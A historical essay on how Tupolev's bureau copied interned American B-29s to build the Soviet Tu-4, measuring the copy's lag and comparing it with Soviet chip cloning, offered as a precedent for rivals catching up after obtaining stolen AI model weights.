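# The Soviet Tu-4, copied from interned B-29s, as a precedent for rapid catch-up in AI

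## How three American bombers came into Soviet hands, 1942–1945

The Tu-4 was a Soviet long-range bomber of the late 1940s. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau copied it from the American Boeing B-29 Superfortress, using three that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Its history is relevant to how fast a rival can catch up once it has a finished example of the leader's best technology.

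People now ask this about stolen AI models. The thing worth stealing is the file of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. A fast follower is a competitor that lets another go first and then quickly reproduces the result. Tupolev's bureau did this by reverse engineering, working out how to make something by taking apart a finished example without the maker's drawings or help. How much its success proves depends partly on what the Soviet Union already had before the first American bomber landed there, which was a good deal.

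### The B-29

The B-29, then the heaviest bomber ever built, first went into combat on 5 June 1944 in a raid on Bangkok. Estimates of the programme's cost vary, but *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) gives the usual figure as about $3 billion, more than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The programme needed four main factories, three modification centres and the largest subcontracting effort in Boeing's history.

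Several features made the B-29 hard to build. The crew worked in pressurised compartments so that they could fly at high altitude. A pressurised hull cannot have large openings for guns, so Boeing put the guns in remote turrets and sat the gunners behind transparent blisters, from which they aimed electrically. A gunner could take over any turret that he could properly aim. Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4* explains that he might be firing a gun some 30 metres from his seat at a target only 300 to 400 metres away, so his line of sight differed greatly from the line of fire. General Electric's analogue computers calculated the correction. The four Wright R-3350 engines each gave 2,200 horsepower and had two superchargers. To reduce drag, Boeing specified smooth skin joints and flush rivets, whose heads lie level with the surface.

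Boeing flew the first B-29 before engineers had designed many of its key systems, and the early production aircraft were unreliable. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare puts the service life of the first R-3350 engines at 15 hours. HistoryNet reports that crashes caused by malfunctions killed more airmen than the Japanese defences did. These faults were part of the reason B-29s on long raids from China sometimes could not get home.

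### What the Soviet Union had already

Soviet designers already had experience with big aircraft, and in 1940 the country had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Tu-4 BULL*. After Germany invaded, Soviet factories concentrated on fighters and ground-attack aircraft. By the spring of 1945 the air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft, but estimates in Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* put its serviceable four-engined bombers at only 32, all of them Pe-8s, an outdated and highly unreliable type. Four-engined bombers were so scarce that one regiment near Orsha, in Belarus, flew a dozen American B-17s that Soviet mechanics had restored.

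The industry behind this air force was large and had built American Wright engines under licence for years. Arkady Shvetsov's engine bureau had a prewar agreement with Wright, and Military Review notes that one of the bureau's own engines, the M-71, was close to the B-29's R-3350. Soviet industry therefore already had engineers who understood the ancestry of the R-3350 and plants that could make something like it. It was much weaker in electronics, radar and plastics, and had little practice in building complicated aircraft in quantity. Wartime plants had used largely unskilled labour to build 33,000 Il-2 attack aircraft, which were sturdy and had few instruments, but quality tended to fall as designs became more complex.

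Stalin first tried to get heavy bombers through Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States supplied its allies with war materials. He asked three times, and Washington refused each time, though it sent medium bombers, fighters and transports. In 1943 Soviet officials added the B-29 to a long list of aircraft, apparently hoping that nobody would notice. The request amused the Americans, who turned it down. A later request for 120 B-29s got no answer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

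According to Smithsonian magazine, Soviet spies had collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 even before the American flying ace Eddie Rickenbacker visited the Soviet Union in 1942 and talked freely about the new bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the visit to June 1943 and treats his talk as the first the Russians heard of the aircraft. FAS lists among Western estimates a report that the Soviets had partial sets of B-29 blueprints in 1943, but that report deserves little weight because it rests on the word of a single post-war defector.

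Soviet designers used whatever information the spies obtained in their own designs, and nobody in Moscow tried to build a B-29 from it. In September 1943, according to a second account on Weapons and Warfare, the government told Tupolev's bureau to prepare a preliminary design and a mock-up for a bomber of the same class, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"). It was to have pressurised cabins and remotely controlled turrets, like the B-29, and to carry 10 tonnes of bombs for 5,000 kilometres. Tupolev had the preliminary design ready by August 1944. A rival designer, Vladimir Myasishchev, drew a bomber that closely resembled the B-29. Historians disagree about when Samolet 64 began, giving dates from 1943 to January 1945, probably because they count from different stages of the work. Whichever date is right, the Soviet Union had decided it wanted such an aircraft before it had a plan to copy one.

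### The landings

The first B-29 to land was *Ramp Tramp*, under Captain Howard Jarrell, on 29 July 1944. It had taken off from China to bomb a steelworks at Anshan in Manchuria. According to VVS Air War's *The Soviet Union's B-29 Superfortresses*, Jarrell was the last of 96 to leave and spent two hours at high power catching up with the formation, which left him with fewer options when something went wrong on the way back. Accounts differ on whether the cause was an electrical failure, engine trouble or anti-aircraft fire. He turned for Vladivostok, and Soviet fighters escorted him to Tsentralnaya-Uglovaya, a naval airfield about 30 kilometres east of the city.

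The sources disagree on this date, as they do on several others. Both American magazines give 29 July, Weapons and Warfare gives 20 July, and *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996) gives 7 July. Andrei Kandalov spent more than fifty years at the Tupolev bureau and is a valuable witness to its work, but his book transposes two digits of *Ramp Tramp*'s serial number, and the American date seems safer for the landing.

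On 20 August 1944 Japanese defenders crippled the second aircraft, *Cait Paomat II*, over Yawata, on the island of Kyushu, and its pilot, Richard McGlinn, strayed into Soviet airspace. He and his ten crewmen parachuted into the Siberian forest, and the empty bomber hit a mountainside near Khabarovsk. Russian Life's *Lost and Found in Siberia* (2003) reports that the men did not get back for more than five months. Soviet teams collected the wreckage and sent it to Moscow, so Tupolev eventually had three whole aircraft and the remains of a fourth.

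Two more came down at Tsentralnaya-Uglovaya in November, both after setting out to bomb an aircraft factory at Omura, also on Kyushu. The *General H. H. Arnold Special* arrived on the 11th. By one account it had flown through a typhoon and lost an engine, its radar and its gun-control system; by another it had been in anti-aircraft fire. *Ding How* followed on the 21st, after a Japanese fighter hit it. Its copilot, Jack Schaefer, who was on his first combat mission, recalled in an account published by HistoryNet that the flight engineer had shut down one engine and was unsure of a second, and that there was not enough fuel to reach friendly territory in China. Most of the crew expected the Russians to repair and refuel the bomber. On the approach, Schaefer was surprised to see another B-29 parked at the airfield. After they landed, Soviet soldiers ordered the crew out at gunpoint.

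### Why the Soviet Union kept them

The reception seemed odd to the crews, but the Soviet Union, an American ally against Germany, was neutral in the war against Japan. In April 1941 it had signed a five-year neutrality pact with Japan, under which each would stay out of any war that third powers waged against the other. A neutral country is supposed to intern bombers from either side that land on its territory, holding both the aircraft and the crew, rather than let them refuel and return to the fighting. Stalin had strong reasons to comply. Most of his army was fighting Germany, so he could not risk a Japanese attack, and Japanese forces in Korea and Manchuria were within easy reach of Vladivostok.

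The Soviet practice of interning American bomber crews dated from April 1942, when one of the bombers from the Doolittle raid on Tokyo landed near Vladivostok. The Soviet government publicly announced that it would intern the crew, which HistoryNet describes as a signal that Tokyo understood. The practice applied to every type of American aircraft that landed in the Far East afterwards, and it began long before anyone could have had the B-29 in mind. The airmen usually got out secretly. In January 1945 the Soviet secret police staged an "escape" for about 130 of them, including the B-29 crews, and drove them into Iran in American-made trucks.

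The Soviet Union kept the bombers. *An American in Moscow*, from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, judges this legal, and Weapons and Warfare agrees that the internment itself was. What happened later is more open to dispute. Moscow denounced its neutrality pact with Japan in April 1945, and Weapons and Warfare holds that it should then have returned the aircraft. VVS Air War argues that denouncing the pact was not a declaration of war, so the Soviet Union, as a neutral, still had to hold airmen who landed on its soil. By August the Soviet Union was at war with Japan and no longer neutral. Some sources report that a fifth B-29 came down among Soviet forces late that month. The Soviets returned that aircraft and its crew to the Americans.

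The United States made no concerted effort to recover the three bombers and asked the returning crews to keep quiet, because good relations with Moscow took priority. According to Weapons and Warfare, American officials also held back because they thought three aircraft could make little difference to Soviet air power and did not believe Soviet industry could copy them. The Soviet Union thus obtained the bombers through accident and the law of neutrality, while espionage had supplied only papers.

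### The order to copy

Because the bombers had landed at a naval base, the navy tested them first. Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, its commander, gave the job to Semyon Reidel, a test pilot and engineer who read English. *Ramp Tramp*'s crew had destroyed their papers in the air, but Reidel found flight and maintenance manuals in one of the aircraft. The manuals did not explain how to manufacture a B-29. Reidel's team used a dictionary to relabel every switch in the aircraft, and on 9 January 1945 he flew it to Romanovka, a base with a long runway. The two pilots under him had two days to learn the aircraft and sat an examination on the third.

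The tests continued for months. The measured performance was somewhat below the American figures, as expected of worn aircraft. Kuznetsov's report to Moscow still praised the aluminium alloys, pressurised cabins, remote guns, bombsight, radar and instruments, much of which Soviet industry could not then make.

Tupolev had designed an airframe for Samolet 64, but Soviet industry could not yet supply the navigation, radio and weapons equipment it needed. Developing that equipment at home would have occupied dozens of institutes for years, and the long-range air force expected no new Soviet-designed heavy bomber in service before the early 1950s, according to Ingenium. The interned B-29s already had such equipment installed and working. It is not certain who first proposed copying them. Air & Space Forces Magazine says it was reputedly Air Marshal Alexander Golovanov, while Military Review names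 Myasishchev, who would have been arguing against his own design.

According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin summoned Tupolev and one of his aides in the early summer of 1945. They assumed he wanted to hear about Samolet 64 and brought an album of colour pictures of it, but Stalin talked about the B-29 and told Tupolev to copy it in the shortest possible time. Weapons and Warfare reports that the order took the form of a directive of the State Defence Committee, the small body through which Stalin ran the war, and then an order of the commissariat in charge of the aircraft industry, but it dates neither. Smithsonian magazine dates the formal launch of the programme to 22 June 1945, without naming the document, and other accounts give only "June". If there were two documents, 22 June may well be the date of the second. Tupolev first inspected the aircraft he was to dismantle on 10 July, and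 the government did not approve the bomber's main characteristics, such as its weight and speed, until 26 February 1946.

Tupolev objected to the copying because he thought it foolhardy, believed that Samolet 64 could beat the B-29 in range and payload, and disliked reproducing a foreigner's design. We know this chiefly from Leonid Kerber, a radio and instrument specialist who worked beside him and whose memoir circulated in the Soviet underground press in the early 1970s. Kerber was well placed to know what Tupolev thought. It is harder to say whether Tupolev was right about the aircraft, since Samolet 64 never got past a mock-up and so never flew long enough to reveal problems such as engine fires.

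Tupolev's other objection was about time. After examining the B-29s, he told Stalin that a duplicate would take at least three years, according to Duffy and Kandalov. He had been a prisoner of Stalin's secret police until 1941 and was in no position to insist. Stalin replied that the first examples would fly in the air parade of August 1947, a little over two years away.

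## How the copy was made, 1945–1947

In June 1945 Semyon Reidel landed *Ramp Tramp* at Izmailovo, a naval test field in north-east Moscow. The bomber had red stars on its wings and still had its American name on its nose. Tupolev now had three B-29s near the capital and gave each a different job. His teams took apart the *General H. H. Arnold Special* at Moscow's Central Airfield, in the only hangar big enough for it. *Ding How* stayed intact on the ground, so that engineers unsure about a part could see how it fitted in a complete aircraft. *Ramp Tramp* kept flying, to supply performance figures and train the crews who would test the copy. The wreck of *Cait Paomat II* supplied some parts.

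### Taking the bomber apart

Tupolev, a heavy man, got stuck in the duct between the two pressurised cabins at the start of his first inspection, on the night of 10 July. He joked afterwards that the Americans evidently did not feed their airmen properly.

His orders were to dismantle the aircraft by reversing the sequence in which Boeing and its subcontractors had assembled it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Before removing anything, technicians marked where each hydraulic line and wire ran. They then numbered, labelled, measured, photographed, weighed and wrote up each component. Other specialists analysed its materials. The hardest to analyse were the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, which came from an American chemical industry with no close Soviet equivalent. A design team then took the component apart to draw it, and the drawings went to a factory with an order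 for a duplicate.

When the duplicate came back, Tupolev's staff laid it beside the American original and compared their weights and test reports. Tupolev made the decision himself, and Duffy and Kandalov recall that it was very often "You have to do better, and quickly."

Later accounts differ on how many drawings the copy required. Von Hardesty, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum who researched the project with Russian historians, gives 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, made by a thousand draughtsmen. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a January 2001 report on his research, gives the same two figures, so it is not independent confirmation. Others write of 105,000 drawings, most likely because someone confused the number of parts with the number of drawings. The safer number is 40,000, which is also plausible because one drawing can serve for any number of identical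 parts.

Plant No. 22 at Kazan, which was to build the bomber, received the manufacturing drawings in April 1946, according to the reference site Nuclear Companion. If most of the 40,000 drawings were ready by then, nine months after the inspection, each draughtsman had finished about one a week.

Tupolev's bureau could not have made the parts itself, so it called on about 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations. Many of them had never made anything like what they were asked to produce.

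### Why Stalin wanted an exact copy

The parts of a finished aircraft already fit one another, so changing one tends to force changes elsewhere. Duffy and Kandalov give the example of electrical wire, which Soviet factories made in metric sizes. The nearest size to an American wire was always a little thicker or thinner. Thicker wire added weight, while thinner wire carried less current, so the equipment it fed might need altering too. Making such adjustments across 100,000 components would have turned the copy into a new design. Stalin had just turned down a new design, Samolet 64, because he did not want to wait for one, so he ruled that the bomber must match the B-29 exactly.

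The rule also cut short many arguments. Some suppliers lobbied for their own products or methods. In an ordinary project, a supplier who said his pump was better than the specified one might get a hearing, and might be right. On the Tu-4, Tupolev could answer him by pointing to the Boeing sample.

Stalin's order to copy the B-29 exactly could be foolish in particular cases. The B-29's short-wave radio was an old design, and the B-25 bombers that the United States had sent under Lend-Lease carried a newer and better one. The radio industry was willing to copy the newer set. The air force agreed that the bomber should have it but, because of Stalin's order, would not approve the change until Tupolev's bureau promised that the set would meet all requirements. This made the bureau responsible for the change. Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's radio specialist, recalled that the engineers needed a senior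 general's permission even to put Soviet parachutes in the aircraft.

### Beria and the deputy ministers

The air force had reason to be careful. According to Smithsonian magazine, Stalin had removed both the wartime head of the aviation industry, A. I. Shakurin, and the air force commander, Alexander Novikov, accusing them of sabotage for failing to provide the means for a long-range bomber. Stalin supervised the new project through Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938 and was in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Beria was often rude and threatening to his equals but polite to subordinates, including Tupolev. He was a capable organiser, and people who delivered on time and to standard were relatively safe from him.

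As a designer, Tupolev had little authority over a rubber works or radio factory that belonged to another ministry, so he asked Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, to name one person in each ministry who would answer for its deliveries. Mikoyan often chose deputy ministers. The ministries placed the orders with police backing, and the suppliers reported to Tupolev on quality. If a part was late or badly made, the official responsible had to explain it to Beria.

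An engineer, I. M. Sklyanskiy, tracked the work daily. For every part ordered, he filled out four cards: one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, any other ministry involved and the factory. His timetable covered a wall of an exhibition that filled two floors of the bureau's building on Radio Street. Each major component had a booth there showing the deadlines met, the deadlines to come and the name of the manager responsible, and telephone lines ran to the factories. CBS News reports that the factories reported their progress almost daily. Tupolev's associates worried about what would happen to Sklyanskiy if something went wrong, because he had already been a prisoner of the police and his brother had been deputy to Leon Trotsky, Stalin's enemy.

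Stalin once announced that he would visit the exhibition. The police searched the building, locked the doors and told the staff to keep their hands out of their pockets and never to stand behind him. The staff waited until two in the morning, when Tupolev told them the visit had been cancelled.

It is hard to say how much of the speed came from fear. Fear kept people at work for 12 to 14 hours a day, at the worst times with one day off a month, and it made a deputy minister pay close attention to landing-gear parts. It also made officials refuse to sign off on the right answer about the radio, even though they knew it. The system of cards and named managers did not obviously depend on fear, and Sergei Korolev later adopted Tupolev's arrangement with the ministries for the Soviet space programme.

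### Inches and millimetres

The aluminium skin is the best example of what an "exact" copy involved. The standard thickness on the B-29 was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm). Soviet mills worked in metric gauges and could not roll sheet to that thickness.

The engineers went through the aluminium parts one at a time, worked out how strong each had to be, and chose a Soviet sheet slightly thicker or thinner than the American one. The skins they settled on ran from 0.8 to 1.8 mm. A skin of 1.8 mm throughout would have weighed 13 per cent more than one of the standard 1.5875 mm, reducing the bomber's range or bomb load. Using 0.8 mm throughout would have halved the skin's weight but made it too weak wherever the loads were high. On these figures, every square metre thinned from the standard gauge to 0.8 mm saved enough weight to thicken nearly four others to 1.8 mm.

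The finished aircraft was only about 1 per cent heavier than the B-29, and parts of its structure were stronger. The usual figure for the excess is 340 kilograms, on a bomber that weighed nearly 37 tonnes empty. This took considerable engineering, because a measured drawing of a panel shows how thick Boeing made it but not how much load it has to carry. Tupolev's staff had to work out the loads themselves, which they could do because they had been designing large metal aircraft since the 1920s.

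The sources disagree on whether the rest of the aircraft was metric. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the draughtsmen converted every drawing from American units. Duffy and Kandalov write that Tupolev had no time for this and kept the American measurements, so several Soviet industries had to learn to work in inches and did so for more than twenty years. Smithsonian magazine also says he decided against conversion, but then lists use of the metric system among Stalin's concessions. The practice probably varied, with metric units used where the mills left no choice, as with sheet aluminium, and inches used where a part had to fit other copied parts.

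### What they copied, replaced and bought

The engines were the largest departure from the original. Tupolev told Arkady Shvetsov that he did not have to copy the Wright R-3350, and Shvetsov asked to supply a variant of his own M-71 instead. That engine, the ASh-73TK, produced 2,300 horsepower against the Wright's 2,200. Duffy and Kandalov call it a duplicate of the American engine, but the two magazines describe it as a Soviet engine from the same family, which fits better with Shvetsov's earlier work. It had problems at first, as the R-3350 had. But starting from an engine his own factories understood must have been far quicker than copying an unfamiliar one from disassembled parts.

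The bureau also replaced the American .50-calibre (12.7 mm) machine guns with the Soviet NS-23, a 23 mm cannon, which Stalin approved. Duffy and Kandalov give the calibre as 20 mm, probably by mistake. The device that identified an aircraft to its own side's radar had to be Soviet too, because the American one identified aircraft to American radar.

The fire-control system for the remote turrets seemed furthest beyond Soviet industry, because it needed circuits and switches that no Soviet factory had made. I. I. Toropov succeeded in copying it, which amazed Tupolev and later dismayed Western observers. The design was General Electric's, but the copy cannot have been exact, since a 23 mm shell flies differently from a .50-calibre bullet and the computers' corrections must have changed. De-icing was also difficult, as only one of the three intact B-29s had the equipment, but the bureau had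 solved that too by the summer of 1946.

Soviet industry could not make tyres as large as the B-29's, so agents went abroad to buy them on the war-surplus market. According to Ingenium, the Soviet government also tried to buy B-29 wheels and brake assemblies in 1946. When a German newspaper reported that November that the Russians were copying the bomber, most aviation experts rejected the story because they thought Soviet industry was not advanced enough. News of the attempted purchase left many of them speechless.

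Tupolev had complete examples of all these things, so having an example does not explain why some were easier to copy than others. The engines and cannon were manageable because Soviet factories already made similar ones. The engineers could measure the American tyres as often as they liked, but they still could not produce copies. It is unclear from the sources whether the factories lacked the machinery or the tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people and organisations hold but that is not written down or visible in the product.

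Fire control fits this pattern less well, because the Soviet Union had little to build on there and still succeeded. A working example is perhaps most useful in such a case, since it proves that the task is possible and shows one way to do it. But Toropov also had trained engineers, factories that could learn to make his switches, and a claim on resources that hardly any other Soviet project could match.

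### The patch and the flak holes

According to a popular story, the Russians were so terrified of Stalin that they copied their B-29 down to a repair patch on the fuselage and the flak damage in the wings. When Hardesty asked Kerber about this in 1991, Kerber said that such stories were partly true but that Westerners had missed the point. He explained that the bureau copied trivial details so that Beria's police could not accuse it of ignoring Stalin's instructions.

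On this account the patch was real, and so was the care taken to match the American interior paint exactly. Hardesty regards the flak damage as an exaggeration. Kerber was speaking more than forty years later and was loyal to Tupolev, so he had some motive to make the bureau look shrewd rather than servile. But the aircraft supports his account. People copying mindlessly would not have changed the engines, guns and radio, or chosen new skin thicknesses panel by panel. A policeman could see that a patch was missing but was unlikely to notice that a sheet of aluminium was 0.2 mm too thick. Tupolev seems to have read Stalin's order as a demand to quickly build a bomber as good as the B-29, while appearing to follow it more literally. Kerber himself called the result an "analog" of the B-29.

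### From Kazan to the first flight

A Soviet design bureau normally built one or two prototypes in its own workshop and handed its drawings to a factory once the prototypes had passed their tests. Tupolev skipped this stage because the three flying B-29s built by Boeing already served as prototypes. The first Soviet example was to come straight off the production line at Kazan.

The bureau had a full-scale mock-up by late summer 1946 and set up an office inside the Kazan plant. Managers there were hurriedly installing templates, jigs and machine tools, and thousands of workers were learning new trades. Meanwhile, Tupolev's bureau joined the wings, tail, engines and undercarriage of the dismantled *General H. H. Arnold Special* to a new passenger fuselage. This hybrid, the Tu-70, flew on 27 November 1946, six months before the bomber, though Boeing had made much of it.

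The first bomber, still called the B-4, left the assembly hall on 28 February 1947, ten months after the drawings reached the plant. It was the first of twenty that the government wanted for its acceptance tests. Nikolai Rybko, one of three well-known test pilots Tupolev had picked, made the first flight on 19 May 1947, a little over 22 months after Tupolev inspected the B-29. The police had tried to keep the date quiet, but word got round the factory, and thousands of workers crowded the roads and the edge of the airfield and cheered when Rybko took off.

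## What the copy gained, and how later copying fared

### Tushino and the first years in service

Tupolev met Stalin's deadline. On 3 August 1947 three Tu-4s, one of them flown by Air Marshal Golovanov, passed the foreign military attachés at Tushino airfield in Moscow at about 600 feet. Smithsonian magazine calls the event carefully staged. According to Ingenium, the bombers flew that low because they had approached from the wrong direction and had to keep clear of the main formation.

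The attachés at first took the three bombers for the interned B-29s. They decided that the Soviet Union had copied the B-29 only when a fourth aircraft, the Tu-70 passenger plane, flew over. The Tu-70 was more American than the bombers, since it had the wings and tail of an interned B-29, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*. The attachés were still right, because the Soviet Union had interned only three flyable B-29s and four aircraft with B-29 wings had flown over.

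The new bomber was far from ready for service. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control, and the de-icing and landing gear kept failing. One pilot, Rafael Kapreylan, could not fully extend his undercarriage and landed on the starboard main gear. Another, A. G. Vasilchenko, ordered his crew to jump after an engine caught fire. Nine of the eleven men aboard had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the bomber safely. On a flight from Kazan to Moscow, hot air filled the cabins, and Kerber recalled that the passengers arrived so soaked in sweat that their hosts cancelled the reception. The B-29 had gone through similar problems, and some of the Tu-4's probably came from the copied design.

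According to Smithsonian magazine, the Tu-4 became truly operational only in 1948 and 1949, when production reached full capacity. By then, factories at Kuibyshev and Moscow were building it as well as the one at Kazan. In 1950 the long-range air force had nine regiments of 32 bombers, or 288 at full strength, which fits the figure of "more than 270" in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The usual production total is 847, while Smithsonian magazine gives a fleet of 845, citing archives. Some went to China in the early 1950s, giving the country its first credible bomber force.

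Stalin wanted the Tu-4 mainly to carry the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists exploded their first nuclear device on a tower on 29 August 1949, and a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 18 October 1951. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet Union could not have delivered such weapons for many years without the Tu-4. That may overstate the delay, because Tupolev's next important bomber, the jet-powered Tu-16, first flew in April 1952 and dropped the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Tu-4 perhaps brought an air-delivered bomb forward by two to four years, or by more if the Tu-16 depended on what the industry learned from the Tu-4.

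### A bomber without the range

The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. This limit came from the B-29's design rather than from the copying. Boeing had built the B-29 to fly from bases within a couple of thousand miles of its targets, and the United States had allies who could offer such bases around the Soviet Union, while the Soviets had nothing comparable near America. Soviet engineers tried to extend the bomber's range by refuelling it in the air, and they had a workable system by October 1952, but it was eventually used to refuel MiG-15 fighters from Tu-4s.

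American planners still had to allow for one-way missions. The Tu-4 and the jets that followed it prompted the United States to deploy Nike surface-to-air missiles and Skysweep radar-guided guns in the 1950s. According to the subtitle of Ingenium's story, the clone cost North American taxpayers "a fantastic sum of money". The later jets must account for a good part of that sum, but the Tu-4 also forced the richer side to spend, despite its doubtful military value.

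The Korean War, in which the Americans lost B-29s in combat, convinced the Soviet air force that the Tu-4 was obsolete, and by 1954 the air force was gradually dismantling the fleet. The Tu-4 came closest to combat in 1956, when several took off to bomb Budapest during the Hungarian uprising but commanders recalled them on the way.

### Measuring the lag

The Soviet Union copied the B-29 in about two years, as people usually say, but the lag (the time between leader and follower reaching the same milestone) was more than twice as long. The B-29 first flew on 21 September 1942 and the Tu-4 on 19 May 1947, 56 months later. About 22 of those months passed before the first B-29 landed near Vladivostok, 11 more before the order to copy it, and 23 between the order and the flight. Well over half of the lag had therefore built up before Tupolev started.

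Boeing had needed about 25 months from the American army's order for prototypes in August 1940 to the first flight. Tupolev was not much faster, even with the finished aircraft to copy. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since his first example came off a production line and Boeing's was a prototype. But it suggests that copying saved time mainly compared with what Soviet industry could have done alone.

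Copying saved something like two to four years, though the figure is uncertain. The Tu-4 was in service by 1949 at the latest, while the long-range air force had expected an original design in the early 1950s. The saving may be closer to two years, because that expectation came from officers who badly wanted the B-29 and had little reason to be optimistic about the alternative. Tupolev's own forecast that the copy would take at least three years looks too long for the first flight but about right for useful service.

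Other milestones give different lags:

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the B-29 and of its copy | September 1942 | May 1947 | 56 months |
| The same aircraft in regular service | Mid-1944 | 1948–49 | 4 to 5 years |
| First atomic bomb dropped from an aircraft | August 1945 | October 1951 | 74 months |
| First flight of a swept-wing jet bomber that entered service | B-47, December 1947 | Tu-16, April 1952 | 52 months |
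| First flight of an intercontinental bomber | B-36, August 1946 | Tu-95, November 1952 | 75 months |

By 1949 the Soviet Union had a good copy of the B-29, but the United States was already replacing that bomber. The B-36, which could cross an ocean, bomb and return without refuelling, first flew nine months before the Tu-4. The B-47, a jet far faster than either, first flew seven months after the Tu-4.

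### What Soviet industry kept

According to both American magazines, the bomber itself mattered less than what building it did for Soviet factories. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that it brought the whole Soviet aircraft industry into the modern age, down to the most insignificant parts supplier. Smithsonian magazine is more guarded, writing that Soviet technology remained inferior but the industry now had a baseline to build on. People also carried the experience into later projects. Dmitry Markov, who ran the daily work on the Tu-4 as Tupolev's deputy, later led the design of the supersonic Tu-22M.

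The Tu-16 and Tu-95 are the best test of this claim, because Tupolev had no B-47 or B-36 to take apart. *Tu-95* (Valagin, 2013) describes the Tu-95 as the first Soviet intercontinental bomber and the last aircraft design developed on Stalin's order. The Tu-16 trailed the B-47 by 52 months, slightly less than the Tu-4 had trailed the B-29. The Tu-95 was more than six years behind the B-36, but only seven months behind the B-52, the American bomber it had to compete with. The Soviet aircraft industry, which had needed to copy a heavy bomber in 1945, could thus design its own within a few years. It still trailed the Americans, but by no more than it had when copying.

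Soviet industry would have had to master much the same techniques to build Samolet 64, a bomber of the same class, if Stalin had put the same factories and deputy ministers behind it. But the suppliers of its missing equipment would have had to invent it. With the B-29, each supplier received a working sample and could see when he had failed, which probably made the learning faster. The claim that only copying could have modernised the industry still goes further than the evidence, since Stalin never gave Samolet 64 comparable support.

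### Microchips

Soviet planners later applied the same method to electronics, with much worse results, although they had plenty to copy. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, argues that the academic and economic cooperation of the détente years gave the Soviet Union access to American technology with civilian and military uses. Soviet factories cloned the PDP-11, an American minicomputer, and eventually the IBM PC.

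Soviet engineers were capable of designing advanced computers and circuits themselves. *Scientific American* reported in 1970, in a passage quoted in *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), that Russian computer design was as clever as any in the world and that the country lagged in "the quality of production, not design". A RAND study from the same year noted that the Soviets had designed miniature circuits far more advanced than any that observers had found in their computers.

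The historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. In the 1960s a Soviet student returned from the United States with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, ordered his engineers to copy it exactly within three months. The order was much like Stalin's to Tupolev. But engineers can learn little from a finished chip about the temperatures, the purity of the chemicals and the many small adjustments that make a production line yield more good chips than bad ones. Much of this was tacit knowledge, which engineers at Texas Instruments had picked up by trial and error.

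Tupolev's staff could not learn everything by examining the B-29 either, as the tyres had shown. But they needed only hundreds of aircraft and could check and reject parts one by one. A chip factory must make enormous numbers of parts too small to correct by hand, so its success depends on the manufacturing process, which the copier cannot see.

Miller also stresses how fast chips improved. As a rough calculation, if the number of transistors on the best chip doubles every *T* months, a copier who is *L* months behind has chips with 2^(*L*/*T*) times fewer. With doubling every 24 months, a lag of 56 months, as with the Tu-4, leaves the copier with about a fifth of the leader's transistors. That ratio will not improve even if every copy succeeds. Bombers aged more slowly, and the B-29 was still bombing Korea eight years after its first flight. The same delay therefore harmed Soviet electronics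 far more than it had harmed Soviet aviation. A country that organises its industry around copying also gives its own designers, who in this case were good, little chance to shorten the delay.

### Stealth fighters and the growth of complexity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that weapons in general, not just microchips, have become much harder to imitate. They were responding to a common assumption in international relations that a rising power can save time and money by taking over what the leader has already worked out.

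They argue that this requires the imitator's industry to be good enough already to use what it obtains. They call this absorptive capacity, and it includes laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. The leader's know-how must also reach the imitator. Before the First World War both conditions were fairly easy to meet. Imperial Germany matched the British battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years, partly by applying its civilian steel, chemical and optical skills to naval use. Since then, weapons have come to need specialised skills with no civilian equivalent, and the know-how has spread across thousands of people, each of whom could take only a fraction of it abroad.

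Gilli and Gilli count Stalin's Soviet Union among the powers that "could easily imitate foreign military technology". Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that by the 1970s the Soviet approach was no longer enough. "Easily" understates the effort behind the Tu-4, which took 900 organisations and the secret police. The B-29 also fits poorly with one of their measures of complexity, the number of components in a combat aircraft, which they say rose from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29 already had about 105,000 in 1944, roughly a third of the modern figure, and Tupolev's bureau still managed to copy it.

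Their evidence on precision and software is stronger. If Tupolev made a skin panel slightly too thick, the plane was only a little heavier. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its low visibility to radar. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. A patient engineer could trace the B-29's fire-control computer wire by wire. But the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, could not even taxi straight without its flight-control software, and no one could have learned how to write that software by looking at the airframe.

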